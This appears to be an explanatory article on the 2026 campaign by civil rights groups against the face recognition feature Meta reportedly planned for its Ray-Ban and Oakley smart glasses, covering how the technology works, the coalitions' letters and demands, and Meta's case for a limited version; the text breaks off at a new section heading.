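# The 2026 campaign by rights groups against face recognition in Meta's smart glasses

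## The glasses, the reported Name Tag feature and how face recognition works

In spring 2026 two coalitions of American civil society groups told Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to abandon a face recognition feature it was reportedly planning for its smart glasses. The Consumer Federation of America's *Meta Rayban Letter* (2026) had 64 signatories and went on 31 March to Meta, its eyewear partner EssilorLuxottica, the White House, federal agencies, several state attorneys general and congressional leaders. On 13 April, 75 organisations wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and their letter is available from the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), a state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union.

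Meta internally calls the feature "Name Tag". It would let the wearer of the glasses find out who they are looking at. Meta has not released it, and outsiders know about its design mostly from employees and others who spoke to reporters anonymously, from one internal document, and from code in a phone app.

### The glasses

Meta makes the glasses with EssilorLuxottica, a French-Italian company that owns Ray-Ban, Oakley and large chains of opticians. The two have worked together since they launched Ray-Ban Stories in 2021. EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026) lists Ray-Bans that take prescription lenses, Oakleys for athletes, a model with a small display inside the lens, and a cheaper line that went on sale in June 2026 from $299. The glasses have a 12-megapixel camera and six microphones, and they play music, take calls, translate conversations and answer questions about what is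 in the camera's view.

EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) reports sales of more than 7 million pairs of the glasses in 2025. Road to VR's *Meta Sold Over 7 Million Smart Glasses Last Year* gives a total of 2 million from late 2023 to February 2025. Revenue from the glasses almost doubled again in the second quarter of 2026, and in September Meta showed a new Ray-Ban model and audio glasses without a camera, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta Connect 2026* (2026).

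On the models now on sale, the wearer activates the camera by pressing a button on the arm of the frame or saying "Hey Meta" and a command. Buyers need the Meta AI phone app to set up the glasses, and the app imports photos and videos by default, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that signed the April letter. The app matters because a phone has far more computing power and battery capacity than the glasses, and because outside researchers later found face recognition code in the app.

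A small white LED on the front of the frame serves as a recording light for bystanders, meaning anyone in view who is not wearing the glasses. Meta (2026) says in an FAQ that the light blinks briefly for a photo and throughout a video, and that it has no off switch. The company also says the camera shuts down if the wearer covers the light or, since a July 2026 update, destroys it.

On most models of Meta's glasses, the camera can be in use while the light is off. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), a white paper, separates "active capture", where the wearer keeps the picture, from "AI features", where the assistant uses the camera to answer a question and the wearer saves nothing. The light signals active capture but can stay off for AI features, because Meta reasons that people would stop noticing a light that blinked all the time. Meta promises to protect bystanders in those cases by other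 means, "like removing key identifiable information". Only the 2023 model lights up for every use of the camera. However, Sunglass Hut, a chain owned by EssilorLuxottica, tells customers that the light stays on for the whole of a live AI session. The two statements may concern different models or features, but a bystander cannot tell which applies to a particular pair of glasses.

A face lookup that returns a name and saves no picture seems to count as an AI feature under Meta's definition. Nobody has reported what the light would do while Name Tag was running.

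### From a face to a name

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and then searches its stored lists for a similar one.

Face recognition software first finds the face. A detector, which is a program trained on many example pictures, scans the image, draws a box around anything that looks like a face and usually marks the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then crops the picture to that box and rotates and scales the crop until the eyes sit in standard positions. Without this alignment, a tilted head could change the result as much as a different person would.

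A neural network then converts the aligned crop into a faceprint, a fixed-length list of numbers. Engineers train the network on photographs of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The faceprint captures whatever visual detail helps with that task, so its individual numbers don't correspond to simple measurements such as the width of the nose or the gap between the eyes.

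Comparing two faceprints is simple arithmetic. One common measure treats each list as an arrow in space and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom divides out the lengths of the arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. If faceprints had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

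Two photographs of one person almost never give identical faceprints, so an engineer has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software accepts a match. With a threshold of 0.9, the 0.96 pair above would count as the same person. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches, in which the software treats two different people as one, while raising it makes the software miss more people it should recognise, for example because of poor light or a new beard. Only a better network or better pictures can reduce both kinds of error.

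Meta's own code follows this outline. In June 2026 the security researcher Buchodi described feeding a test photograph to unused code in the Android version of the companion app, in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (2026). The software detected the face, computed a faceprint of 2,048 numbers, searched an index stored on the phone and, when it found a match, displayed a notification that read "Person Recognized". Buchodi had to start the process by hand and could not show that any of it ran for ordinary users. A test with one image also can't measure accuracy, but it does show that a phone can carry out every step without sending the picture to a server. Meta pulled the code a day after WIRED found it, as Constantin reported in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026).

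The number of comparisons the software has to make depends on the task. A phone that unlocks for its owner makes one, checking the faceprint of the person holding it against the owner's stored faceprint. Engineers call this verification, or one-to-one matching. Name Tag would do identification, or one-to-many matching. To name someone the wearer sees, the software must compare the new faceprint with every entry in a gallery, the stored set of faceprints with names attached, and return the closest entry if it clears the threshold.

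The chance of a false match grows with the number of faces in the gallery. Suppose, for illustration, that at a given threshold the software mistakes two strangers for the same person once in every 100,000 comparisons. A stranger who picks up someone's phone then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking it. If glasses compare the same stranger with a gallery of 500 people, the chance of at least one false match is about 1 in 200. With a gallery of a million, the software would return about ten wrong candidates, on average, for every stranger scanned. An engineer can raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but the software will then miss more of the people who are in the gallery.

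The gallery also determines whom the glasses can name. If it holds only the wearer's thirty colleagues, even a very good camera cannot identify a stranger on a train, whereas a gallery of labelled photographs from the open web would let the same camera identify many strangers. The phrase "face recognition in glasses" is too coarse to argue about because it leaves out this important design choice, which the wearer never sees.

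Even with a small gallery, the software must detect a stranger's face, compute a faceprint and compare it with the entries before it can establish that the face is not in the gallery. The glasses would therefore measure the faces of bystanders they could never name, even if the software deleted those faceprints a moment later.

### What the New York Times reported

Most of the public account of Name Tag comes from a New York Times article of 13 February 2026 by Kashmir Hill and colleagues, which also ran as the Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026). Four people involved with the plans, who were not authorised to discuss them, told the Times that Meta meant to add the feature as soon as that year. It would let wearers identify people and get information about them through Meta's AI assistant. The reporters also saw an internal document from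 May 2025 that acknowledged "safety and privacy risks". It proposed starting with attendees at a conference for blind people, which Meta did not do that year, and described the political climate as convenient for a launch. Three of the sources said Zuckerberg wanted the feature to set the glasses apart from competitors' devices and to make the assistant more useful.

Two of the sources said that Meta was still working out whom the feature would recognise. The Times described two possibilities, each with a different gallery.

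In one version, the glasses would recognise people the wearer is connected to on a Meta platform. The gallery would then be about as large as the wearer's contact list, and the typical use would be remembering the name of someone they had met before. Who the glasses could recognise depends on what counts as a connection. Two people become Facebook friends only when both agree, whereas anybody can follow a public Instagram account without asking. The Times article does not specify which kind of connection Meta had in mind.

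The other version would identify people whom the wearer may not know but who have a public account on a Meta service such as Instagram. The size of its gallery would depend on how many people have public accounts with usable pictures of their faces, not on how many people the wearer knows. Every wearer could in principle identify the same enormous set of strangers.

Two people familiar with the plans added that Name Tag would not be a universal face recognition tool that let wearers look up anyone they came across. That is a meaningful limit in the connections version but a much weaker one in the public-account version, where the gallery would leave out only people with no public Meta account. Somebody who opened an Instagram page to sell pottery would be included. The sources' statement fits both designs, so it doesn't show which one Meta was leaning towards.

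A limit on Meta's gallery also does not restrict other people's software. The same article describes two Harvard students who in 2024 identified strangers on the Boston subway by using the camera in ordinary Ray-Ban Metas with the gallery of PimEyes, a commercial face search tool. The episode could be evidence that anyone determined enough can already do this harm, or a preview of what happens once people no longer have to combine the tools themselves. Meta told the Times it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach if it released anything.

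Meta considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but, according to the Times, pulled back over technical challenges and ethical concerns. Ryan Mac reported in February 2021 that Facebook was considering the technology for its upcoming glasses, judging by the headline of his BuzzFeed News article, which Senator Markey's office (2026) cited in a March 2026 letter to Zuckerberg. Later in 2021 the company also closed the system that suggested names for faces in Facebook photos. Hill and colleagues link the revival of the idea to the Trump administration's closeness to large technology companies and to the unexpected commercial success of the glasses. Buchodi's test suggests that the technical obstacles have at least shrunk since 2021. The two coalitions and Meta now disagree about the ethical concerns.

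### Super sensing

On current glasses, Name Tag would presumably run only when the wearer asks. Meta is also developing a mode, internally called "super sensing", that would not need a request.

The Information, a technology news outlet, described the assistant in May 2025. According to UploadVR's *Next-Gen Meta Smart Glasses Set For 2026 Could Recognize Faces*, which relays the story, the assistant would run in the background for hours, up from roughly 30 minutes on the glasses of the time, and might remind a wearer to pick up forgotten keys or stop for dinner ingredients. Meta was exploring face recognition as part of it. In February 2026, the Times's sources went further and called recognition a key feature. They said the glasses would keep a record of the wearer's day and could bring up a task when the relevant colleague came into view. To do that, the software would have to check faces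 continually, without a request for each one.

In July 2026 the Financial Times added detail about a prototype. According to the summary by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, the prototype captures audio continuously, takes a photo every few seconds, and has an assistant that the wearer can later question about what they saw or heard. Meta would not store the raw footage and the wearer could not retrieve it. A Chinese summary of the same report, IT之家's *Meta正研发“超级感知”智能眼镜* (2026), says that the glasses send extracted data to Meta's servers for the assistant to search, and that a software update might one day bring the mode to glasses already sold. The claim about the update comes second-hand from unnamed sources, but if it is right, the millions of pairs already in use could become super sensing devices. Meta told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it does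 not comment on internal prototypes.

All three news organisations reported discussion inside Meta about the recording light. Zuckerberg had questioned whether it should stay on during super sensing or be replaced by another signal, and by July executives had talked about leaving it off, though the plans could still change. Leaving it off would fit the white paper's rule for AI features. But the safeguard Meta offers when the light is off is to remove identifying information, which is much harder to reconcile with a mode meant partly to recognise the people in view.

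## The two letters and the argument for abandoning the feature

Opposition to Name Tag began on 13 February, the day the Times published its story. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and nine state privacy regulators that day to investigate the plan and block it (EPIC, 2026). In its *Safety Advisory* (2026) of 26 February, Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, asked shops, schools, hospitals and places of worship to ban the glasses and post signs at their entrances. On 17 March three Democratic senators, Ed Markey, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, sent Zuckerberg questions about how the feature would work. According to Senator Markey's office, Zuckerberg had until 6 April to reply.

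The March letter came two weeks after the senators' letter, and the April letter followed 13 days later. Both reach the same conclusion, and *Meta urged to halt facial recognition glasses rollout, disclose law enforcement ties*, a trade news report in Biometric Update, describes the April letter as restating similar arguments. But the March letter is a few paragraphs of denunciation sent to a long list of authorities, while the April letter is a footnoted argument addressed to one man, with six demands at the end.

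### The March letter

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, led the March letter with UltraViolet Action, a women's rights group. According to EPIC, its government recipients included the FTC, the Justice Department and the heads of important congressional committees. The Consumer Federation of America's press release, *Over 60 Civil Society Groups Oppose Meta's Plan to Integrate Facial Recognition* (2026), stresses how varied the signatories are. They range from the AFT, a large teachers' union, and Consumer Reports to state groups such as Louisiana Progress.

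The list of signatories that the Consumer Federation of America published includes 61 organisations, though the signatories call themselves 64 civil society organisations. The list has 65 lines, two of which name the National Partnership for Women & Families. The 64 different names include two individuals who sign as survivors, the activist Leah Juliett and the public health professor Spring Chenoa Cooper, and a podcast called There Are No Girls On The Internet.

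Much of the letter is about the glasses Meta already sells. The signatories argue that wearers can secretly record video and audio, that the recording light is barely noticeable and easy to disable, and that moderators and data labellers around the world could see whatever the glasses record. (Meta's update against tampering with the light came later, in July.) They say face recognition would multiply the danger, presumably because a leaked recording does more damage when it comes with names. They believe the feature would harm wearers and everyone around them, and would help scammers, blackmailers, stalkers, child abusers and authoritarian regimes. They also warn of "acute and unnecessary national security risks" but don't explain them. They may have been thinking of strangers identifying soldiers or intelligence officers.

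The letter refers to Meta's "stated intention" to launch while civil society groups were busy with other things, but Meta had not announced any such intention. It appeared in the internal document that the Times saw, which was ten months old by then. Although the letter went to several agencies that could investigate Meta, the signatories don't ask those agencies to do anything. They ask only that Meta "reverse course", and promise to use every means they have to hold the company accountable if it doesn't. The letter is more useful as evidence of the range of groups that object to the feature than as an argument against it.

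### The April letter

The national ACLU, its Massachusetts branch and the New York Civil Liberties Union organised the April letter. They addressed it to Zuckerberg and copied Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, and Francesco Milleri, EssilorLuxottica's chief executive.

The list of signatories has exactly 75 names, though some reports say "over 75". The error may come from the headline of an ACLU of Massachusetts press release, which includes the phrase "ACLU and 75 Organizations" and so implies that the ACLU is a seventy-sixth signatory. Eleven of the 75 are ACLU bodies: the national organisation, nine state or regional affiliates, and the New York affiliate, which goes by its own name. If the ACLU is counted once, the coalition has 65 members.

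Those members include domestic violence coalitions, teachers' unions, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, EFF, groups that want to decriminalise sex work, and Old Dykes Against Billionaire Tech Bros. Many work only in Massachusetts, where the ACLU was then lobbying for a privacy bill. Thirteen organisations, including EPIC and Fight for the Future, signed both letters under the same name. UltraViolet Action signed in March and UltraViolet in April, so 14 organisations signed both if those two are counted as one. Together the letters have about 125 different signatories.

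On the day of the letter, the ACLU also opened a public campaign. ACLU of Massachusetts' *Eyewear, Not Spywear!* (2026) asks people to send Zuckerberg a message rejecting the feature and promotes the Massachusetts bill. Kade Crockford, who directs technology and justice programmes at the Massachusetts branch, wrote an accompanying essay, *Mark Zuckerberg has a dystopian vision for a surveillance society* (2026). Crockford writes, "It turns out we have time, after all," in response to Meta's internal document, which had predicted that groups like the ACLU would be too busy to fight a launch.

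### Why the groups want no version of it

The April coalition does not ask Meta for a safer Name Tag. As Engadget's *Meta warned by dozens of organizations* puts it, "The letter isn't asking for safeguards." The reasoning, which the signatories spread over several pages, comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can obtain meaningful consent from all the people the glasses would scan.
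2. Wearers would identify people silently, so bystanders would not find out and could not object.
3. The worst harm would fall on people who have the most to fear when a stranger or an official learns who they are.
4. Design changes, opt-outs and added safeguards would leave these problems in place, so Meta should abandon the feature.

The signatories give little explanation for their point about consent, but the way the technology works provides one. If a woman tells Meta that she never wants its glasses to recognise her, the software can honour her refusal only by measuring her face, comparing it with stored faceprints and finding that she is the person who refused. Her face would still be scanned, even if the opt-out stopped the wearer from learning her name. Asking for consent in person works no better, because a wearer can't ask everyone in a train carriage, and a wearer who asks a stranger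 for permission could usually just ask for their name.

Silent identification removes the informal protections that people now have. Someone who sees a phone pointed at their face can turn away, complain or leave. Crockford's essay opens with three imagined encounters: a man with an online audience calls a woman by name and taunts her about abortion, a rejected stranger on a bus recites his target's home address, and a parent at a children's party knows where a newcomer went to university. The last is unsettling even though it involves no crime or malice. In all three, the target finds out only because the wearer speaks. A stalker who said nothing would give the victim no reason to complain to the police or to Meta, so any safeguard that relies on complaints would be much weaker.

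The coalition adds that a wearer could use a name to look up a person's address, workplace, marital status or hobbies in data that Meta and other companies hold. The signatories say stalkers and scammers could "conceivably" do this in complete stealth, which is suitably cautious wording for an unreleased product. Even if Meta limited Name Tag to a first name and surname, the wearer could still type them into a search engine, and Meta would have no control over the results.

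The signatories treat the Harvard students' demonstration on the Boston subway as a preview of Name Tag. If Meta chose the version that covers public accounts, millions of wearers could do something similar without any technical skill. This is a sensible reply to the objection that anyone determined can already identify strangers, because most people who might look up a face on impulse would not build a tool to do it.

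The argument is weakest where it moves from "these problems are serious" to "no design could fix them". One of the two versions of Name Tag that the Times's sources described would recognise only the wearer's own connections, yet the signatories write as though the feature would let wearers profile "every person they encounter". Meta could ask each of a wearer's Facebook friends whether that wearer's glasses may recognise them, and a friend who agreed would have little to complain about. The first two premises would still hold for strangers in view, whose faces the software would measure, but those strangers would stay anonymous to the wearer. Most of the dangers in the letter come from strangers learning names, so the limited version would avoid many of them. It would not help someone whose abuser is a former partner and still a Facebook friend.

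The signatories answer that the danger lies in "the technology itself", but they don't develop the point. Hartzog makes a fuller argument in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, which they do not cite. He calls for a ban, arguing that even seemingly harmless uses make people accept the technology, and that American law then speeds up the slide towards mass surveillance. His central term is obscurity, roughly the protection people have because strangers find it hard to work out who they are. On this view, a friends-only Name Tag is dangerous because once millions of people wore glasses that recognised friends, Meta would need only a larger gallery of faces to recognise strangers, and the public would already be used to the idea.

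That is a prediction about habits and politics, which is harder to establish than the claim about consent. Face unlock on phones could support either side, since it has made face scanning ordinary, yet 75 organisations were still outraged by the scanning of strangers. The coalition could reasonably reply that Meta would control both the gallery and the timing of any expansion, so by the time the prediction could be tested, the glasses would already be in wide use.

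Neither letter discusses what anybody would lose if Meta dropped the feature, or mentions blind and low-vision people, who have an obvious use for it. The three senators did acknowledge that face recognition "may offer real benefits" to them. Those benefits may not matter if the feature crosses "a red line society must not cross", as the April signatories write, but readers who want to weigh the harms against the benefits will find only the harms in the letters.

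### Who the coalition says would be harmed

In the April letter, the coalition warns that private individuals wearing the glasses could endanger several groups. It argues that abusers and stalkers would use them to find and follow survivors of domestic violence. It says that men in smart glasses already film women and girls covertly, that teenage girls are frightened of classmates who wear them, and that instant identification would turn a nuisance into a "safety crisis". It adds that abusers could also identify and track children. For LGBTQ+ people, the coalition's main worry is that a wearer could out them at a time when, according to the reports it cites, hate crimes and online abuse are rising. It says that visible religious minorities face similar threats of violence and harassment, but it covers them and people of colour in a single sentence, without citing evidence.

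The signatories also say that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) could use the glasses to automate the targeting of Latino, Asian and Black immigrants, and they cite a press report of a CBP agent who wore Meta glasses at a raid in Los Angeles. They expect the same agencies to watch nonviolent protesters, human rights observers and critics of the government more closely, which would discourage people from speaking out. They add that police already watch Black, Brown and Indigenous communities too much, and that face recognition is more likely to misidentify Black and East Asian faces than white ones, which has led to false arrests.

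These claims describe harms from both correct and incorrect matches. The software could expose a survivor in hiding by identifying them correctly, or lead police to arrest the wrong man by misidentifying him. The signatories call the technology both "invasive" and "unreliable", and both can be true because a system used on millions of people will produce many correct matches and many errors. This also strengthens their case against a technical fix, since a more accurate Name Tag would harm fewer people through mistaken identity but make the glasses more useful to stalkers.

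The coalition's warnings extend beyond the people civil rights groups usually defend. It warns that "corporate dissidents" could identify and harass the leaders of pharmaceutical, insurance and oil companies, that politicians and their staff would lose what anonymity they have when they travel, and that opponents of abortion or IVF could stand outside a clinic and identify everyone entering or leaving. The ACLU of Massachusetts adds that people might target public employees over their bosses' politics.

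The executives and politicians are probably on the list of potential victims for tactical reasons, since Zuckerberg runs a large company and legislators vote on privacy bills. Including them also supports the argument for abandoning the feature. If the only victims were people whom abusers or police already single out, Meta could propose special protections for them, such as a register of survivors whom the glasses must never name. Once the list includes oil executives, clinic patients and congressional staff, it is hard to say who would be left off such a register. Crockford writes that Zuckerberg himself can retreat to private planes and estates and won't have to live with the consequences, but few executives live like him.

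### The six demands

The signatories ask Meta to make six commitments in public and keep to them:

1. Release no face recognition features, including Name Tag, on the Ray-Ban or Oakley glasses or on "any other Meta wearable device or product".
2. Disclose any known cases in which people used Meta wearables for stalking, harassment, or domestic or sexual violence, and explain what Meta did about them.
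3. Disclose any past or current discussions with law enforcement agencies, including ICE and CBP, about agents' use of Meta wearables or about giving government agencies data from them.
4. Disclose any internal deliberations or plans to engage with such agencies about the wearables.
5. Commit to meaningful engagement with civil society, affected communities and independent privacy experts before any decision to put biometric identification into consumer devices.
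6. Stop opposing privacy laws under which Meta would need "explicit user consent" to collect or process biometric data.

The signatories also ask for a written reply but set no date for it.

Only the first demand would settle the dispute over Name Tag, but it is broader than the coalition's case against naming strangers requires. Taken literally, it would forbid a future Meta headset from unlocking when it recognised its owner. That is one-to-one matching, which the owner can easily agree to and which need not involve any bystander. EFF, one of the signatories, gives phone unlocking as an example of acceptable private use. The coalition probably wanted a rule too simple for Meta to reinterpret.

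The three disclosures the coalition demands would be useful whatever Meta decides about the feature, because they concern glasses that people already wear. If Meta has received reports of stalking with the current models, those reports would be better evidence about the likely effects of Name Tag than anything either side has offered. The coalition doesn't ask for technical details about the feature, such as whom the gallery would include or how long Meta would keep faceprints, though the senators had asked about both a month earlier. It may have considered these details irrelevant because it opposes every version of the feature.

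The commitment to consult fits awkwardly with the demand never to release the feature. If Meta ruled out face recognition, it would have nothing left to consult about on faces. The two demands don't overlap entirely, because "biometric identification" also covers voices and other bodily traits, which the first demand leaves out. For faces, though, the commitment reads like a fallback in case Meta refuses to rule the feature out. Many negotiators ask for more than they expect to get, but this fallback gives Meta an opening. The company could hold a round of meetings with privacy experts, announce that it had listened, and launch the feature.

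### Whether a consent law fits the argument

The last demand raises a harder problem, because the signatories ask Meta to stop fighting laws that make legality depend on consent while saying there is "no way to obtain meaningful consent" from everyone affected.

The two positions fit together if the law requires consent from the person whose face the software measures, because a consent rule that a company cannot meet works as a ban. Suppose a statute forbids a company to compute a faceprint without the person's prior written agreement, and a wearer walks through a station with Name Tag running while 300 people pass in front of the camera. Meta would need 300 agreements before the first scan, and it could not tell whose agreements it already held without scanning the faces, so it would have to keep the feature switched off in public. EFF similarly says that requiring written opt-in consent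 would stop a shop from scanning everyone who walks in. It opposes outright bans on private face recognition, partly because they would also outlaw phone unlocking and demonstrations of the technology's flaws. EFF could therefore sign the April letter asking one company to drop one product and still oppose a law against all private use.

The demand refers to "explicit user consent", but a bystander is not a user of the glasses and may not use any Meta product. Under a law that required consent only from users, Meta could scan everyone else once the wearer and the holders of accounts in the gallery had tapped "I agree" in the companion app. In their letter, the senators had asked separately about how Meta would get consent from users and about everyone else whose biometric data the glasses capture.

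The coalition most likely meant the stricter kind of law. The Massachusetts bill that the ACLU was promoting would, in Crockford's description, stop companies from collecting "our biometric data unless it is strictly necessary" for a service "we requested". If "we" means the people whose faces the glasses scan, the bill would stop Name Tag from scanning anyone who hadn't asked for it. If the wearer's request were enough, Meta could argue that scanning strangers was strictly necessary for the service. Crockford plainly intends the first reading, but a court would go by the statute's text.

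Even a well-drafted consent law would not satisfy everyone who accepts the coalition's premise. In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, Selinger and Hartzog (2019) argue that people cannot give valid consent to face surveillance because its risks are too opaque for them to judge. They add that even valid individual consent would not protect a collective interest in obscurity. On their view, Meta could persuade a hundred million Instagram users to tick a box and satisfy the law for those users without obtaining valid consent. EFF's proposals would limit the damage, since it also wants to forbid companies to charge more or offer worse service to people who refuse. But they would not protect the collective interest, because people who agreed would still help make face scanning normal for those who refused.

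The two demands are compatible, but the consent law is weaker and, as the signatories worded it, could leave bystanders unprotected. They had a practical reason to ask for both, since Meta could withdraw a promise more easily than it could get a law repealed. In June, after Meta removed the face recognition code from its app, EFF argued that the public cannot rely on the goodwill of large technology companies and needs privacy laws that let individuals sue.

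## Meta's argument for a limited feature

Meta has defended Name Tag in a few short statements to reporters and in a longer podcast interview with its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, in July 2026. In February the company said only that it was weighing its options. By July, Bosworth was describing a specific design in which the glasses would name only people the wearer had already met.

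### The statements of February and April

In its February statement to the Times, which the Oman Observer reprinted, Meta gave two reasons for considering the feature. It said that it often hears "about the interest in this type of feature" and that "some products already exist in the market".

In April Meta put more emphasis on the second reason. "Our competitors offer this type of face-recognition product; we do not," the company said, as quoted in Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy*. It promised "a very thoughtful approach" if it ever released one. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* dates that promise to April, the month of the ACLU coalition's letter, but Meta may not have meant it as an answer to the coalition. Neither Meta nor EssilorLuxottica responded when WIRED asked about the letter, according to Road to VR's *Meta's Reported Plan to Add Facial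 Recognition to Smart Glasses Slammed*.

These statements are hard to argue with because they commit Meta to very little. Meta could take a very thoughtful approach and then release either version the Times described, or release neither.

### Bosworth's version

On the 8 July episode of his podcast, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, asked Bosworth whom Name Tag would identify. Andrew Couts of WIRED quotes Bosworth as answering, "Somebody you met in person with your glasses on who introduced themselves". The wearer could also add someone by telling the glasses to remember them ("OK, this is David"). The names would be available only to that wearer, and only while the glasses were on. Social Media Today quotes Bosworth as saying that the people the glasses remember would be "encrypted locally to your device".

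Bosworth's gallery would start empty and grow as the wearer met people, whereas both designs the Times's sources had described in February drew on accounts on Meta's platforms. It might include a plumber with no Facebook account, but would leave out a Facebook friend the wearer had never met in person. For most wearers it would probably hold a few hundred faces, so false matches would be much rarer than with a gallery of millions.

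Bosworth wants to solve what he says Meta calls "the cocktail party problem". At parties, he sees people he has definitely met before but can't recall their names or when they last spoke. He told Thompson that both of them would use the feature. He also said that blind people's most common request to Meta is for help knowing who is in the room, and that a group of veterans with traumatic brain injuries, who often struggle with memory, had asked for something similar.

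Bosworth described this modest version years before the coalition's campaign. According to *ID by Eyeglasses*, a 2021 news item, he told Bloomberg News before the first Ray-Ban glasses went on sale that year that face recognition could remind wearers of the names of people they had met. The idea is older still. *On Technologies for Automatic Facial Recognition* (Schneier, 2023) quotes an article about a device that a Facebook engineer wore on his head around 2017. The article suggests that similar technology could remind someone at a cocktail party that an acquaintance had children to ask about.

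The Times's sources also said Zuckerberg wanted to set the glasses apart from other companies' devices, at a time when Meta expected new competition from firms such as OpenAI. This commercial motive doesn't refute Bosworth, since a company can make money by solving a real problem. But it could give Meta a reason to loosen the limits, because an assistant that recognises more people in more situations is probably easier to sell. In August 2026 a Meta patent filing described a much more extensive use of the technology. According to 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*, the system detects who is in the frame, makes a clip whenever one of them does something, and assembles a highlight reel of the wearer's evening. Companies patent many things they never build, so the filing is weak evidence of a plan.

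### How much the limits would protect

The strongest version of Bosworth's argument is that Name Tag would tell wearers only what someone has already told them. If David gave a wearer his name in March, he loses very little when the glasses repeat it in June. The wearer might otherwise have forgotten it, but few people think they have a right to be forgotten by everyone they introduce themselves to. A diary or a phone contact with a photograph does the same job more slowly. Under this design, the glasses would not name strangers, so neither the man with an online audience in Crockford's essay nor the rejected stranger on the bus could use them to learn an unknown woman's name.

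Much would depend on how a face gets into the gallery. A wearer who says "remember this person" supplies the label, so the command could work on someone who never introduced themselves, perhaps from across a café, unless Meta found a way to prevent it. If the glasses instead remembered people who introduce themselves, they would seem to need microphones that listen for introductions, whereas on current models the wearer has to wake the assistant.

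Bosworth also wants more than names. At parties he asks himself, "When was the last time we talked? What's the context here?" A faceprint doesn't contain that information, so the glasses would need some record of earlier meetings, which is much closer to super sensing than to a name badge.

Bosworth and Meta mainly argue that the feature would have no central database. Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels told WIRED that the feature under consideration was distinct from linking the glasses to "a central database of people in the world", and that Meta was not building that capability. If the faceprints stayed on wearers' phones, Meta could not search everyone's gallery at once, and a hacker who got into its servers would not find them there. Encryption would protect the people in a gallery from someone who stole the phone, but not from the wearer, whose glasses must read the gallery to work.

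A gallery stored on a phone can still be very large. The faceprints in Buchodi's test had 2,048 numbers each. At four bytes per number, one faceprint takes up about 8 kilobytes, so 500 acquaintances would need 4 megabytes and a million strangers about 8 gigabytes. Many phones have that much free space, so Meta could in principle send a very large gallery to each phone and let the phone do the matching. Strangers' protection therefore depends on the "met in person" restriction, and Meta has been less emphatic about that than about the database. WIRED suggests a legal reason for the emphasis: matching on the phone may help Meta argue that it complies with state biometric laws.

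### "Some products already exist"

Meta's statements don't name the competitors, and the claim is true or misleading depending on which products it covers.

Products for blind people are the closest to Bosworth's design. OrCam's MyEye, a small camera that clips onto glasses, could announce the names of people whose faces its owner had stored. Microsoft's Seeing AI phone app offered something similar, and it too was limited to people the user had added. Photo apps from Apple and Samsung also compute faceprints on the phone, but they use them to sort pictures the owner already has, not to name someone in front of a camera. Both companies have faced lawsuits over those apps under the Illinois biometric law.

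PimEyes, at the other extreme, presents itself as a way for people to find pictures of themselves online, but the Harvard students used it to identify strangers on the subway. If Meta had this sort of product in mind, its existence is a poor reason to add another.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the commercial motive, since face recognition could hardly distinguish Meta's glasses if rival glasses already had it. Most likely, "competitors" meant specialised devices and apps, and Meta would be the first to put the feature into glasses that sell in the millions. Google, Samsung and Amazon have announced glasses and Apple is reportedly working on several pairs, but Road to VR does not mention face recognition in any of them.

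Meta made a related argument in 2024, when the students published their demonstration. Its spokesperson Dave Arnold asked a reporter to confirm that PimEyes would work with "ANY camera", according to 404 Media's *Well, Well, Well*. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler independently wrote that anyone could already do everything the students did without Meta's glasses. Siegler was discussing the demonstration and not Name Tag, but his point helps Meta because it implies that people could still identify strangers by other means if one company's feature were banned.

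404 Media conceded that Arnold was right but replied that he had missed why the students chose these glasses, which let them identify dozens of people who never noticed. This is a good reply, and it complicates Bosworth's case. He wants the feature in glasses because a wearer can use it during a conversation without taking out a phone, but a wearer with worse intentions would value it for the same reason.

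### Who wants it

Meta says it often hears of interest in face recognition, but it has not published figures to support this. The claim is still plausible. A February 2026 column, *Meta will ruin its smart glasses by being Meta*, also describes face recognition as a requested feature, while warning that the risks are high. Mike Buckley, who runs the accessibility company Be My Eyes, told the Times that he had talked with Meta for a year about glasses with this feature for people with little or no sight.

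Those requests come from people who would wear the glasses. A reader poll on the news site Android Authority gives a slight indication of how others feel. Horne (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, asked readers what they thought of smart glasses having facial recognition. About an hour after publication the poll had 69 votes:

| Answer (summarised) | Share |
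|---|---|
| Firmly against ("Oh hell no!") | 68% |
| In favour | 14% |
| Acceptable if limited to people the wearer knows | 14% |
| Undecided | 3% |

The percentages correspond to 47 people against, ten in favour, ten who would accept something like Bosworth's version, and two undecided. The poll is not a reliable guide to public opinion, because the voters were self-selected, they had just opened an article about hidden face recognition code, and the wording of the answers was hardly neutral. It does separate the limited feature from the unlimited one, as any serious survey on Name Tag would have to. Such a survey would also need to ask people how they feel about being recognised, since many who would like help with names at a party may not want everyone else there to have it.

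### Camera phones and "social learning"

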